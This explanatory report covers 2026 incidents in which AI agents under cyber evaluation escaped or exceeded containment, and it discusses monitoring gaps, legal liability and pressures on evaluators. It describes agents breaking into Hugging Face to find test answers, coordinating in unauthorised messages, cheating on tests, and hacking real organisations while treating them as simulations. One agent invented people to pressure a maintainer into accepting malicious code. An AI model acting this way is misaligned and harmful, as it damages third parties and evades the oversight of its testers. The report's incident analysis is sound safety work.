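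### OpenAI's test

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it ran the test on its own systems, with reduced safeguards, in virtual computers that it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents escaped, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

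The design of the test contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read a paper about the test that described a second check, on how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's grader didn't include that check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

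Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, OpenAI staff connected the two events the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

It could have acted much sooner. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. On 5 July the security team opened an incident. It repaired the affected system, and the cyber tests then resumed. The people leading the response didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

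The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An outside evaluator who tested only products about to launch would not have seen it. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

OpenAI has since locked away that model's weights, delayed some large training runs and isolated its tests more strictly. It is also using more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning automatically. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

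### Tests built by Irregular

The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened in tests it ran with Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Irregular built the simulated networks and Anthropic wrote the instructions for its model, Claude. Those instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the companies.

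In one test, Irregular's background check missed that the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

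Nobody noticed the three breaches until Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found them on 24 July. It started contacting the affected organisations three days later. The earliest of the three dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had detected anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth breach, from January, that the search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

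Anthropic also revised its explanation of the breaches, which in July it had attributed more to a badly configured test than to any fault in the models. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, treating the real internet as a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't, and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, and it usually kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. They also reran the unreleased model, which mostly continued its attack, so the decision to stop that Anthropic reported in July may have been luck. Anthropic had an obvious interest in blaming the set-up, but it published the correction itself and has given METR wide access to check it.

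Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, the one with the unlucky name. That doesn't explain all of Anthropic's breaches, since the first three each involved a different scenario. But it does show that, with so few specialist evaluators, one firm's mistake can affect several developers at once.

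Irregular withdrew the faulty test and, according to Semafor, cut off internet access in all its tests until it has a better way to contain the models. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under conditions described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, evaluators should seal the test environment and verify the seal before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model which targets are off limits, and run a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds.

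### UK AISI's test

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, while it was comparing an old simulated network with a new one. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

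The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, so no agent broke out of containment. It also hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible within its intended scope. These instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and published an account on 4 August. But the team only detected the activity through general network monitoring, about three days after it began, and nobody had been watching the agents live.

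The test also began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that the institute could have prevented the incident by introducing live monitoring as soon as it learned about Hugging Face. The institute admits it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. It will now require staff to justify this access for each test, monitor agents as they run and check that tasks have a solution.

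| Test | Who noticed first | Time before the testers noticed | Time from noticing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 8 days after the break-in, with warnings since late May | 2 days |
| Anthropic and Irregular, first three breaches | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | 6 days |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | About 3 days | 7 days |

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that Anthropic had its model's full written reasoning, whereas UK AISI received only summaries through the API, which the institute warns may be less faithful. This makes it harder for the institute to determine whether the agent's reasoning treated its targets as real, which it is still trying to work out.

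### Why the counts don't give failure rates

Comparing UK AISI and Anthropic by incidents per run may be misleading. UK AISI would have a failure rate of 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2%. Anthropic's first search found six runs, which would give a rate of 6 ÷ 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. UK AISI's rate would be almost 2,000 times higher.

The two numbers measure different things. UK AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude got into somebody's real systems. By Anthropic's definition, UK AISI's count might be close to zero. The denominators also differ. All of UK AISI's runs had open internet access, whereas Anthropic searched every run in which Claude might have obtained it, probably including many that were properly sealed off from the internet. Irregular's own estimate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, uses a third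 denominator.

The results also depend heavily on which models are tested. In UK AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models never did, so an evaluator that tested only those five would have reported no unsanctioned actions.

The runs also weren't independent. Some of UK AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so one bad run could make the next more likely. OpenAI's agents worked together on a single long intrusion, which can't be divided into separate failures. Finally, the known cases depend on who has looked for them. Anthropic's breaches would probably still be unknown if OpenAI's models hadn't been caught.

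### Who is legally answerable

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for people who break into computers on purpose. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, report that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They point to a provision on recklessness and argue that a company could be reckless if it disabled the safeguards on a capable hacking model but left it connected to outside networks.

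The argument has a gap because that provision covers recklessly caused damage only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular or UK AISI meant an agent to enter a third party's systems.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that the graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. The worm did far more damage than Morris had planned, and an appeal court upheld his conviction. But Morris sent his program to other people's computers on purpose, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents away from them. UK AISI's case is a little closer to Morris's because it deliberately gave its agents internet access, though not to attack anyone.

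British law has a similar problem, because the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Act, which predates autonomous agents, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be a crime.

A civil claim for negligence is more promising. The victim would have to show that the testers failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, as Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) explains. American judges sometimes treat a precaution as reasonable if

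B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose that checking a test network costs $5,000, and that an unchecked network has a 1% chance of causing $2 million in damage. Since 1% of $2 million is $20,000, a tester who skipped the check would be negligent. (These figures are invented.)

Every published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Anthropic and Irregular could argue that almost nobody expected this kind of accident in April. UK AISI would find that harder to argue about a test that began days after OpenAI's disclosure. A claimant would also need to have suffered harm, though, and the institute has found none.

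OpenAI has faced the most legal attention. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Executive Order 14409 directs the US Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

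State immunity doesn't explain why UK AISI has had an easier time. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally lets people sue the British government for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer. An American victim might find it harder to sue at home, because US law protects foreign governments from many claims. Whether victims can sue hasn't mattered so far, because the most serious attacks failed. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service but then helped the institute clean up.

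If CAISI made the same mistake, an American victim could seek damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act excludes claims over many decisions that involve policy judgement, and the government might argue that choosing to test a model with internet access was one of them. A simple configuration error would be harder to defend this way.

Private contracts haven't visibly changed the outcome either. Anthropic and Irregular can agree on which of them pays for a mistake, but they can't sign away the rights of a company outside their deal. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as though it alone were responsible. The business relationship did delay Irregular's public report, which Irregular held back until its customers had commented.

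Liability could also make testers less open. OpenAI's timeline of missed warnings would be as useful to a lawyer suing the company as it is to other evaluators. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to weaken a safeguard and the reasons for it. In court, such records would help a careful tester and hurt one who had ignored a warning. That seems fair, as long as fear of lawsuits doesn't stop testers from publishing what went wrong.

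### Political pressure on CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was ousted after four days, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026). The Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

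A department official gave a milder account, saying that Burns was still being onboarded when the department decided to "move in a different direction", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The official praised Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, for his scientific leadership but raised no objection to Burns.

A former employee of a company that CAISI tests could have a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to keep that person away from tests of the company's models. Burns had also worked for OpenAI. If the Post is right, the administration let its hostility to one developer determine who would run the body that evaluates all of them.

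Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only in June, took over CAISI as acting director while continuing to run its parent body.

CAISI's technical work continued despite the turnover, and it published the Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI three days after Fall resigned. The turnover may have affected what CAISI chose to study or publish. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped releasing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject it had covered in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

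CAISI's official duties are also in tension with its independence. The Commerce Department has instructed it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This gives it a reason to be cautious about publishing findings that the EU could use against an American developer. That doesn't mean it has suppressed any, but a purely technical institute wouldn't have this conflict.

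The dispute with Anthropic could make developers wary of telling CAISI about weaknesses, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June over a jailbreak. No public evidence suggests that CAISI changed a test result because of the dispute. Still, a developer's lawyers might reasonably want to know who else will see the findings. The government's testing framework could specify this, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

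### Commercial pressure on private evaluators

Private evaluators can lose access without any politician getting involved. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share unreleased models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short deadlines and limited API access to this dependence. Some testers said they now got days instead of weeks for testing, and some had to share one connection to the model with other evaluators, so they quickly reached its usage limit.

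Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that may involve thousands of simulations. It hasn't blamed the deadline for its mistakes, but short deadlines leave little time to check every network connection or read long transcripts. The company also has a lot to lose by asking for more time. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that investors valued it at $450 million in 2025.

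EquiStamp, another evaluation company, described a more direct case in which a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, or $1 million to $2 million for a set of 20. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would have saved money by shifting the risk to the owners of the systems it found.

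Developers can also use their bargaining power to make evaluators more careful. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept the new containment rules. This appears to include UK AISI, which has no legal right to the models and would have to negotiate any exception. The rules address most of what went wrong in the institute's July test. They also give Anthropic a say in whether a state evaluator can connect an agent to the internet, even when the test is meant to find out what Anthropic's model would do there.
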